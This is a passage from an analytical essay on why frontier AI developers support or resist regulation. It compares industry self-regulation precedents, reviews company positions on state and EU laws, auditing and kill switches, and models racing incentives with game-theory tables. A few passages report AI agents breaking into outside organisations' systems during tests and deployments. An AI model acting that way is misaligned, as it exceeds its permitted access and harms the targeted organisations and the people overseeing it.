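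Members pay for software and for experts to review suspicious orders, while non-members can sell the same DNA without these costs or delays. If screening costs $10 an order, it takes up 1 per cent of the price when an order sells for $1,000 but 10 per cent when the price falls to $100, so cheaper DNA makes it harder to keep screening voluntarily. A customer with bad intentions can also choose a company that does not screen. Members therefore have both a commercial and a safety reason to want a law that covers everyone. In 2024, the American government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for a revised policy.

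### What can AI developers copy?

| Case | What moved the firms | Who proposed the rule | Who could punish a breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Bhopal and public distrust | The trade association | The association, which expelled nobody | Investors calmer, no faster cuts in pollution, fewer accidents in one study |
| INPO | Three Mile Island | A presidential commission, then the utilities | Other executives, the insurer and a federal agency | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, though other causes contributed |
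| Montreal Protocol | The ozone hole, the threat of domestic law and new products | Governments | Governments, partly through trade bans | CFCs almost eliminated |
| Gene-synthesis screening | Fear of misuse and regulation | The companies | The consortium, but only its own members | Wide coverage, but non-members undercut members |

In all four cases, firms accepted a rule partly out of self-interest. These rules worked best where someone outside the group could heavily penalize a firm for breaking them.

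There are about as many frontier AI developers as there were main CFC producers, and fewer than there were nuclear utilities in 1979. They also share a reputation, since a disaster with one company's model could lead governments to restrict them all. Being few and sharing a reputation makes it easier for them to organise an equivalent of INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body. But the chemical industry shared a reputation too, and it used its programme mainly to reassure people.

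INPO can send one utility's engineers to inspect another's plant because utilities have local monopolies, so the visitors have little to gain from what they learn. AI developers don't have local monopolies, and an OpenAI engineer who inspected Google DeepMind's unreleased models could take home valuable secrets. An industry body for AI would therefore probably need independent inspectors.

AI also changes much faster. A reactor runs for decades, so last year's grade is still informative. An AI developer may release several new models in a two-year inspection cycle like INPO's, and each could have abilities that the previous inspection did not cover.

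There is no agreed measure of AI safety. In other industries, inspectors can count emergency shutdowns, and scientists can detect CFCs in the air whether or not a company admits to making them. But Anthropic's own tests of biological knowledge could not establish whether its models were dangerous. Without an agreed measure, an AI standard may certify only that a developer follows its procedures, as the chemical industry's Responsible Care program did.

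DuPont also had much less to lose from a ban than an AI developer would. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of its sales, and it expected to sell their replacements. Anthropic and OpenAI earn most of their money from the models that a strict rule would restrict. A ban on superintelligent AI would let them keep selling their existing products but rule out the more powerful ones that many of their investors are counting on.

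## What rules have AI developers accepted, and what did they support or resist?

The main AI developers had signed several sets of voluntary promises by the time their leaders asked for new limits in November 2026. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois had also passed laws on the safety of the developers' models. The table gives the positions of five developers, with a dash where a company's public position is unclear.

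| Rule | Force | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Main cost to developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Voluntary | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Testing and security work that the largest firms had mostly begun |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Voluntary | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Writing a safety framework, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had |
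| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Would have been law | Hesitant support after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | — | Opposed | Audits, shutdown controls and liability, with extra exposure for Meta's open models |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Risk assessments, documentation and a copyright policy |
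| California SB 53, September 2025 | Law | Endorsed | Wanted federal or EU compliance to count instead | — | — | Welcomed it once signed | Little for firms that already published frameworks |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | Law, in force from January 2027 | Supported | Supported the final version | — | — | — | Similar to SB 53, with faster reporting |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Law | Supported | — | — | — | — | Similar to SB 53 |
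| California AB 1405 and SB 813, 2026 | Laws on auditors | — | — | — | — | — | Little directly, since the duties fall on auditors |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

All five companies signed the first two pledges, and four signed the accord. Nobody could fine them for breaking any of the three. SB 1047 would have imposed the heaviest duties of any American bill in the table, and only Anthropic among the five supported it. Purely selfish firms would behave much like this, but so might firms that thought SB 1047 was badly written.

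### Promises without penalties

In July 2023, AI companies promised the White House, among other things, to let outsiders test their models before release and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that eventually signed, using only what each had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored lowest on protecting weights, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 companies at zero.

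Those zeros are hard to interpret because some of the companies that scored zero may have had good security. A developer loses money if somebody steals its model, so it has a selfish reason to guard the weights, but describing its protections could weaken them. Outsiders could not check those protections, so no rival or customer could have punished a company that broke the promise.

In Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks that named the risks they would find intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The second promise, which resembles the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, is less strict than it sounds because each company chose its own thresholds. A company that wanted to avoid ever stopping could set them high.

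The accord of September 2026 covers more of a company's internal organisation, but no court can enforce it. That same month, a bipartisan group of senators was debating a bill to let the government block unsafe models, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. Congress then left for its pre-election break without advancing the bill. The companies' signatures can't have caused the break, but their promise to police themselves gave the bill's opponents an argument to use.

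### The bill they fought and the laws they accepted

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models, with the power to take licences away. California's SB 1047, a smaller step in that direction, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes its main requirements as outside audits, a "kill switch" for emergencies and clearer liability for harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, saying that the federal government should handle this kind of regulation. That is consistent with Altman's testimony, but Congress was not close to passing a similar bill, so in practice rejecting SB 1047 meant having no such rules.

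Anthropic first asked California legislators to amend SB 1047, an AI safety bill, by dropping a proposed state agency and limiting lawsuits brought against developers before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a year old, also said that California should probably pass the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

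SB 53 replaced most of these demands with transparency requirements. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. According to CalMatters, the law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills at least 50 people, involves a chemical or biological weapon, or causes losses above $1 billion. The five companies in the table had already published safety frameworks after Seoul, so the law mostly made an existing practice mandatory. Large developers must also report critical safety incidents, but CalMatters notes that this covers only incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. So a company might not have to report an AI agent that broke into another firm's computers and hurt nobody.

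The RAISE Act changed in a similar way. New York's legislature passed a version in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the version that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated, which was much closer to SB 53. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic also helped pass SB 315 in Illinois.

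In a June 2026 essay, Amodei explained why the company had preferred transparency laws. He argued that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that already published most of what these laws require.

The European Union's AI Act binds every developer that sells a general-purpose model there, and the code of practice is one way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign the code, complaining of legal uncertainty and of demands that went beyond the Act, but it must still obey the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, so refusing to sign the whole code doesn't always mean that a company objects to the safety rules.

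The EU can also impose much larger fines, up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide revenue, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year could gain $200 million by skipping a test that both laws required. California's fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to pay. The European fine could reach $600 million, which would deter it if the chance of paying that amount were above one in three. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all signed the code attached to the European law, but refusing to sign would not have exempted them from its fines.

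### Who should be able to block a model?

By the summer of 2026 several developers were asking for more than transparency. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan within five weeks of one another. All three wanted independent testing before release and an American-led body to set standards. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) later compared the public positions of five companies and found wider differences. The next table draws on that comparison and on what the companies said in October and November.

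| Company | Who may block a model | Who audits | What happens to state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The government, with a role for the courts | Independent evaluators, paid from a common fund | States may exceed a federal minimum in most areas |
| OpenAI | Unclear, though developers must be able to shut systems down | Independent auditors each year, with separate technical reviews | State laws lead towards a national standard |
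| Google | Developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body | Established audit firms each year | No explicit position on overriding it |
| Microsoft (plan from 2023) | A licensing agency | Outside testers, as part of licensing | Criticises the current patchwork |
| Meta | Nobody before release | No proposal | Not addressed |

Amodei's June plan would regulate AI models like aircraft. An outside evaluator would test each model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the model's release.

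By October Anthropic wanted restrictions to apply earlier in a model's development. In a letter to Newsom, it proposed that evaluators report dangers to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to suspend a model's release, its use inside the company or its further development. In November Amodei proposed risk assessments before training and limits on using new models to build better ones. Each step would affect more of Anthropic's own work. A company can earn money from its existing models while it waits for permission to release another, but a halt to training also delays every later model.

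The power would still be narrow. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026), relaying reports in Politico, says that the attorney general would have to find an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic's draft federal bill would allow a model to be blocked only if it risked killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. An official might struggle to prove such a risk for a model that had broken into several companies without hurting anyone. Requiring a court order also protects a developer from a sudden restriction like the one the Commerce Department imposed in June, but a dangerous model could stay in use until the judge decided.

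Anthropic wrote that every frontier developer should be able to stop its models quickly, but that withdrawing a whole model makes sense only in extreme situations. It would usually prefer to disable one agent or cut off one customer. News reports describe this position differently, though their accounts mostly fit together. CNA says Anthropic opposes requiring developers to build kill switches for entire models, while Infobae says it backs shutdown mechanisms.

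In its letter of 20 October, OpenAI also supported emergency shutdown procedures. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, a comparison of the two letters on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI would require developers to use these procedures as well as build them. Depending on the danger, a company might have to halt training, isolate an agent or cut its internet access. OpenAI would divide the duties among developers, cloud providers and the businesses that use a model, according to what each controls. But OpenAI did not propose letting a government block a high-risk model, Infobae reports.

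In the two-firm race, a company that profits from rushing has no reason to press its own emergency stop, so a rule requiring it to do so needs an authority that can detect and punish violations. On 30 November OpenAI asked for limits on how capable superintelligent systems may become relative to people, but did not say who would enforce them.

Google wants an industry-funded Federal AI Regulation Organization, supervised by the government. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify to it that it had met the requirements. Pielemeier and colleagues contrast this with giving the government power to block models at its discretion. Microsoft's published plan goes further by proposing licences for models and for the data centres used to train them, but it dates from 2023. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said around the time of the November statements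 that there was "no path forward without regulation", according to VandeHei and Allen.

Meta rejects government review before release and says that delaying a release by even a month could make the United States lose its lead. It offers instead to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials would learn about dangers early, but Meta would still decide whether to release the model.

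### Who checks, and who pays?

In the two-firm race, an expected penalty of 5 kept both firms careful. If an auditor that wants to keep its client reports only half of the breaches it finds, the expected penalty falls to 2.5. Both firms then rush again, so a lenient auditor can make a law useless even if its wording stays the same.

Auditors' independence can be at risk even when developers don't pay them. Rif Saurous, who works for the non-profit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the developers keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes his testimony.

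Anthropic's letter makes the most complete proposal. Developers would pay into a state-run fund instead of hiring evaluators themselves. Officials would grade evaluators on their reasoning and their record of finding risks, and could assign them to developers by lottery or rotation. Evaluators would have about as much access as a bank's outside auditors, with limits on customer data and unrelated technical details. A company counting on friendly evaluators would be unlikely to propose this, so the letter weakens the suspicion that Anthropic expects METR to approve its models.

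Under OpenAI's plan, auditors would check once a year whether a company had followed its published policies and the law. Technical reviewers would separately examine the evidence that a model was safe whenever serious risks arose during training, testing or internal use. Under Google's plan, auditors would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own stated process. The chemical industry's outside certifiers did much the same, and researchers found no clear effect on emissions or accidents. Meta's plan doesn't mention outside audits.

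California has begun to regulate AI auditors. AB 1405 creates an auditor registry, and SB 813 concerns standards for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would check developers. Governor Newsom sped up work on the state's auditor laws in September. In November his expert panel recommended that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of any that lose their independence, and consider assigning evaluations to licensed auditors.

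### What happens to state laws?

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. By 2026 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, was promoting "reverse federalism", which accepts state safety laws for now as a bridge to an eventual national standard. States would lead on matters such as child safety, while the federal government would handle national security and the most technical reviews.

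Anthropic's position shifted further. Amodei fought a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI, and in its June framework the company opposed overriding state law unless a federal law matched or exceeded its own proposal. By November, in a passage thezvi quotes, he wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed. Anthropic was no longer offering to accept the loss of state laws in exchange for a strong federal one, while California was preparing stricter rules.

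### Money beside the statements

Publishing an appeal costs companies almost nothing, so their political spending is a useful check on what they say. Leading the Future, a group that campaigns against a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He and his wife gave about $25 million in 2025, according to campaign filings. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

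Brockman helped pay for a campaign against the sponsor of a law whose final version OpenAI supported. A year later he signed OpenAI's appeal for limits on superintelligence. The money was his own, not the company's, and he could consistently want strong national standards while opposing state laws. He may also have changed his mind. Still, his donations make it harder to believe that OpenAI supported state laws enthusiastically.

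Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift shows that the company was willing to spend money in support of regulation, but it is only about a fortieth of 1 per cent of the $81.3 billion that UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says Anthropic raised by selling shares in November. A company seeking rules that hurt its rivals would spend money in the same way, so the gift is better evidence that Anthropic wants regulation than of its reasons for wanting it.

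Among AI developers, Meta's spending matches its statements most closely. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was spending $65 million on state elections to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Meta also spent about $26 million lobbying the federal government on all subjects in 2025, compared with roughly $3 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What changed in 2026?

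The most obvious trigger is that summer's break-ins. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, with about 700 of some 1,200 agents taking part, according to METR's investigation. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had misconfigured.

Anthropic first asked for a power to block models in June, so the break-ins cannot explain that request. Hassabis and Altman had also published their plans by mid-July, when Hugging Face was only just disclosing the attack. In his June essay, Amodei instead cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. He wrote that tougher measures might soon be necessary but that "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". By September he was calling for the industry to slow down. The break-ins may well have contributed to that change, though AI was also doing more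 of the work of building its successors over the same months.

The appeals for a slowdown had a clearer effect on politicians. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on outside evaluators and a kill switch, both of which had been in the bill he vetoed two years before. In November his panel recommended more than either company had asked for. Its proposals would let state officials order an emergency shutdown, without first going to court, if a developer refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the state could limit the use of AI to design AI. The attorney general also sued OpenAI that week over attacks by its agents. In Washington, by contrast, Trump called the appeals a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters.

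The Business Times says that sweeping Democratic victories in the November elections, together with worries about security and jobs, made safety legislation more likely. This gave any company that preferred a mild law to a harsh one a stronger reason to make proposals. It could explain some of what the companies said on 30 November, but not Anthropic's requests in June, when legislation was less likely.

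Anthropic's sale of shares is another possible motive, since warnings that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it to investors. Karpf noted in September that the company was preparing the sale while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion and two profitable quarters in a row. But Amodei published his most demanding proposal 11 days after the sale on 19 November, when he should have become quieter if the sale were the main motive. Staff and founders may still have cared about the share price, but a law that could halt the company's next model is an unlikely way to support it.

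Cheaper open models also put pressure on the leading developers. In November Amodei backed three bills to tighten controls on exports of advanced technology, including AI chips. The bills would hurt Chinese developers, who publish many of these models, and do Anthropic little harm. He presents export controls as a matter of national security, but they could also benefit Anthropic commercially. In its October letter, OpenAI accepted that a developer cannot always switch off independent copies of an open model, so it would not hold the developer responsible for machines the developer doesn't control. This suggests that OpenAI was not trying to drive open models out of the market, since a firm with that aim would have demanded that developers be able to switch off every copy. However, OpenAI publishes some open models too, so the exception also protects OpenAI.

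### How well do the selfish explanations fit?

| Explanation | Cases it predicts | Cases it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Firms accept duties they already meet | The early pledges, SB 53, the final RAISE Act | Anthropic's support for SB 1047 and for a power to block models |
| A mild rule heads off a harsh one | OpenAI's view of SB 53, the accord, Google's self-certification | Anthropic's wish to let states go further |
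| A rule hurts rivals more | Support for costly audits, Amodei's chip-export bills | Opposition to SB 1047 by OpenAI and Google, exemptions for small developers |
| Inspection reassures customers and insurers | Anthropic's and OpenAI's requests for independent evaluation | Any request for a power to block models, Meta's silence on audits |
| Certification protects firms from lawsuits | Opposition to liability in SB 1047 | Amodei's refusal of any such protection |
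| Firms don't know who will win | Wide agreement on the early general pledges | Anthropic's strongest requests, made while it was ahead |
| A leader wants to freeze the order | Anthropic's call for a slowdown, Meta's resistance | Anthropic's support for SB 1047 before it led, OpenAI's call for limits |

The best explanation is that companies mostly accepted duties that placed little burden on them, and that the laws that passed were the least demanding. Meta's refusal to sign the European code fits this explanation if signing would have added burdens that the Act alone did not. The explanation doesn't account for who proposed the rules. Legislators and campaigners proposed most of them until 2026.

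The idea that firms back mild rules to forestall harsh ones explains the behavior of OpenAI and Google fairly well. After SB 1047, a transparency law looked attractive by comparison. OpenAI also asked California to count compliance with federal or European rules as compliance with its own, which would have made the state's law milder.

The theory that firms support regulation to raise their rivals' costs explains AI developers' positions less well than the developers' critics suggest. OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047, even though it gave large companies seeking protection from newcomers some reason to support it. The bill's high threshold would have exempted small start-ups, but its costly audits would have burdened any growing developer that crossed that threshold. Perhaps the three companies expected to lose more from liability than they would gain from the audits. The theory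 fits the export bills much better, because Anthropic's rivals would bear nearly all of the cost.

Uncertainty about who will win the AI race does not explain firms' positions in 2026 well, because it should have made firms in the middle the keenest on rules and the leader the most reluctant. Anthropic was ahead by most accounts when it asked for a slowdown, while Meta, which was behind, objected. Those positions make sense if a general slowdown would keep every firm in its place. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader can happily accept a rule that slows all teams equally. A company trying to catch up has good reason to fear that the same rule would keep it behind. Musk is an exception, because he supported SB 1047 when xAI was far behind and also backed the direction of Amodei's September proposal.

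Companies may also, more cynically, ask for rules they expect never to face. Suppose a law would cost a developer $1 billion, and asking for it brings goodwill worth $50 million. If the request raises the law's chance of passing by 2 percentage points, the expected cost is $20 million, and the developer gains by asking. If it raises the chance by 10 points, the expected cost is $100 million, and a selfish developer stays quiet. Such a company would favour a rule in principle but oppose it once it had a real chance of passing.

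OpenAI's path from Altman's testimony in 2023 to its opposition to SB 1047 looks rather like this, but Anthropic's record in 2026 does not, because Amodei asked for more after the elections had made a law more likely. Doing so could still have been in his interest if public alarm had also made goodwill more valuable, but the value of goodwill would have to have grown at least as fast as the expected cost of the law.

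None of the explanations in the table easily explains Anthropic's whole position, which combines a power to block its own models, evaluators it doesn't choose, full liability and freedom for states to set stricter rules. A selfish market leader might want the blocking power in order to slow its rivals, but it would have sought concessions on the other three in return. However, all of this was still a proposal in early December, and there was no bill to test whether Anthropic would stand by it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that some safety experts thought even Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

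California may provide a better test than Congress. Its legislators could introduce bills based on the panel's recommendations from 7 December, including one to let officials shut down a model without going to court first. Anthropic asked for a judge to make that decision. If Anthropic lobbied against the whole bill over this difference, its conduct would look much more like OpenAI's in 2024.

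## Who acts against self-interest, and how much difference can they make?

If selfish motives do not fully explain what Anthropic has asked for, some of the people who run it may be public-spirited. They would still have to deal with rivals they cannot trust. In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, Brennan and Buchanan show how a few selfish players can make everyone else act selfishly.

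They describe a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating gains a player only $1 if the other player cooperates, but $20 if the other cheats. These invented payoffs for two AI developers match those figures.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is careful** | 30 | 0 |
| **Firm rushes** | 31 | 20 |

Suppose the firm is mildly altruistic and values each dollar its rival gets at ten cents. If the rival is careful, being careful too is worth 33 to the firm (30 plus a tenth of the rival's 30), while rushing is worth 31. If the rival rushes, being careful is worth only 3.1, while rushing is worth 22. Being careful therefore gains the firm 2 if the rival is careful and costs it 18.9 if the rival rushes. The firm will be careful only if it thinks the rival is at least 90 per cent likely to be careful, which is the threshold Brennan and Buchanan give.

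If 80 per cent of firms are altruistic in this way, each still expects to meet a selfish rival one time in five, so they all rush, just as they would if none were altruistic. If 95 per cent are altruistic, the altruistic firms can be careful, provided they expect each other to be.

More rivals make this harder. If a firm has four rivals, and one that rushes is enough to spoil the outcome, it has to be about 97.5 per cent sure that each won't rush. With ten rivals, it has to be 99 per cent sure. Brennan and Buchanan add that people who would otherwise cooperate may stop when they see a cheat doing well, because they want their own fair share.

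The table shows how likely a rival must be to take care before a firm will do the same. Even a weak penalty lowers this threshold considerably.

| Weight the firm gives its rival's payoff | No penalty | Expected penalty of 5 for rushing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never careful | 79% |
| 10% | 90% | 67% |
| 20% | 78% | 56% |
| 50% | 51% | 33% |

A penalty of 5 would not stop a firm from rushing if the firm were sure its rival would rush. But the penalty would make a mildly altruistic firm willing to trust a rival it considers only 67 per cent likely to be careful. A public-spirited founder may therefore achieve more by working for a modest rule than by setting a good example. Brennan and Buchanan similarly conclude that institutions should not depend on altruism, though people can be grateful for it when it appears.

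One person's generosity can also give someone else a selfish reason to help her. Brennan and Buchanan borrow an example from the economist Gary Becker, in which a woman gives a man a quarter of every extra dollar she receives. He will then pay $1 to secure her a benefit of more than $4, even if he cares nothing for her. A company that owns shares in a rival is in the same position as the man. It loses if the rival has an accident, but it also profits if the rival races successfully.

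### Can institutions find public-spirited people?

Brennan later became more hopeful about public spirit. In *Democratic Devices and Desires* (2000), he and Alan Hamlin argue that people differ in how strongly they follow moral norms, and that institutions can select the people who follow those norms most strongly. Honest people gain because others prefer to deal with them, and many people also value behaving well for its own sake.

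Brennan and Hamlin think elections select for virtue better than markets do. A shopper who refuses to buy shoes made in sweatshops has fewer shoes to choose from, but a voter gives up almost nothing by judging candidates on their character, because a single vote is so unlikely to decide the election (Brennan's "veil of insignificance"). They therefore expect politicians to be more virtuous than the average voter. A constitution might give politicians more freedom to act than managers have, and might even set their pay lower to attract virtuous candidates.

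Suppose a public post pays 80 and similar work elsewhere pays 100. An applicant who values the chance to do good at 30 will take the post. A selfish applicant will take it only if he can gain more than 20 from the power it gives him. So low pay attracts better people when the post offers little private gain, but it doesn't keep out someone who expects to profit from the office.

Their claim about elections is open to doubt, because voters also care about policy. Jimmy Carter was known for strict personal morality, but he lost the 1980 election to Ronald Reagan, whose economic programme was more popular. Markets may even reward honesty better than elections do, since a customer can leave a dishonest butcher at once, while a voter has to choose among a few candidates. Amodei describes this kind of selection among researchers who choose an employer for its safety practices.

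Brennan and Hamlin still recommend dividing power between institutions and holding regular elections, rather than trusting virtuous people with all of it. People who behave well for the sake of their reputation may stop when a good reputation brings them less, and power with few limits can corrupt those who hold it.

### Founders, and the power they kept

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, often in senior positions, before starting the company in 2021. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they say they left because they wanted a company that put safety first. They gave up good jobs at a leading laboratory with no guarantee of success. Anthropic has since made Amodei, one of the founders, a billionaire, so leaving did not turn out to be a financial sacrifice.

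Anthropic's founders changed what other companies do. Other leading developers published their own safety frameworks after Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* appeared in 2023. But the founders also added a strong competitor to the race, and Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". thezvi thinks the company's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, which is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate.

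Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may lawfully weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company considered this insufficient because the law permits directors to consider the public but doesn't make them answer to it or give them a reason to serve it. So Anthropic created a trust with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes how the prospectus for the November share sale divides power.

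| Shares | Who holds them | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public | One vote each |
| Class F (a single share) | A company owned by the founders | 50.1% of the vote on most matters |
| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of a majority of the board |
| Class E | Employees other than founders | Votes on a few special matters |
| Class N | Mostly business partners | No vote unless the law requires one |

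Public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, so they cannot replace management, whether it gives up profit for safety or safety for profit. The trust is meant to prevent the latter, and the founders gave up formal control of most board seats to create it. However, Zvi, who writes the blog thezvi, finds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. He considers the trust good for corporate governance but not designed for AI safety. The trust gains much more power if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row. That starts a 450-day transition, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear.

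The employees' shares are a version of what Brennan and Hamlin recommend. According to Zvi, an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many of her own shares she has pledged to charity. People who want only to be rich have little reason to get votes this way, so the votes will probably go mainly to employees who have given up money. But people who give to charity don't necessarily have good judgement about AI.

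This structure did not stop the company from dropping an early promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its safety levels, including the warning signs that a model was getting close to it, before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having set out detailed tests for those signs. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version defined the capabilities that would require the fourth level. Writing the tests would presumably have cost far less than pausing development, so this lapse reflects worse on the company than its refusal to pause unilaterally.

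Formal control of a company can give a board little real power, as OpenAI's experience shows. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, and Altman returned within a week. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, but a future board would face the same threat if staff and investors again sided with the chief executive.

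### Employees who speak up or leave

Employees can threaten a developer in ways that trustees cannot. Experienced researchers are hard to replace, and Zvi calculates that Anthropic earned about $6.6 million over the past year for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. But when OpenAI's employees revolted in 2023, they restored a chief executive and protected the value of their own shares. Employees who tried to slow their company down would usually be acting against that financial interest.

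In July 2026, employees of rival developers signed an appeal called *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning would have been, so it is weaker evidence of how strongly they felt. The appeal could still have been useful, because a firm that sees its rivals' employees asking for restraint has some reason to expect more restraint from those rivals. Two months later, Amodei titled his own appeal *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The similar title suggests that he knew of the employees' campaign, but it doesn't suggest that the campaign changed his mind.

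NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who has stayed at the company, puts the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years above 10 per cent (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). A resignation is more convincing than a warning from someone who keeps his salary. However, each worried person who leaves has less influence over what the company builds, and the remaining staff are less worried on average.

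Employees who stayed at their companies had the clearest effect. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Their warnings may have succeeded because the company also had commercial reasons to listen.

### Researchers, reporters and protesters

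People outside the companies have made a difference mostly by informing the public. In September, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May. KTVU reports that Google did so only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. The newspaper had a commercial interest in the story, so the disclosure did not depend on anyone's public spirit.

METR's researchers are a better example, since they could probably earn much more at a developer. From August to October they examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports their estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives their range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that Anthropic redacted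 most of the evidence they found most informative. So what they could tell the public still depended on the company's consent.

Protesters give up their time, and almost all of the benefit they hope for goes to other people. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic is not a safe laboratory, and more than a hundred people protested outside the company in San Francisco. It is hard to trace any particular decision to the protesters, though they may have made politicians more willing to act.

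### When is a sacrifice good evidence?

A selfish developer can call for safety as convincingly as a sincere one, so outsiders learn more from what each gives up. Suppose any developer would gain a reputation benefit worth 5 from a delay, and a sincere one also values the extra safety at 4. If delaying means giving up 3, both kinds will delay, and outsiders learn nothing about their motives. If it means giving up 7, only the sincere developer will delay. If it means giving up 10, neither will, so refusing a very large sacrifice doesn't prove that a developer is selfish.

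Outsiders rarely know these numbers, but they can still adjust their beliefs. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a developer is public-spirited, and that a public-spirited developer would delay its next model 80 per cent of the time. If the developer does delay, the rival should revise its 70 per cent estimate by an amount that depends on how often a selfish developer would also delay.

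| Chance that a selfish developer would delay | Rival's belief after seeing a delay |
|---|---|
| 15% | 93% |
| 30% | 86% |
| 60% | 76% |

In Brennan and Buchanan's example, a mildly altruistic firm had to be 90 per cent sure that its rival would be careful before it would be careful too. If public-spirited developers are careful, the rival can persuade it by accepting a delay that few selfish firms would accept. The firm will keep rushing if the delay is usually good business. A costly act can therefore affect how other firms behave, as well as what outsiders think of the firm that takes it.

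### OpenAI's pauses

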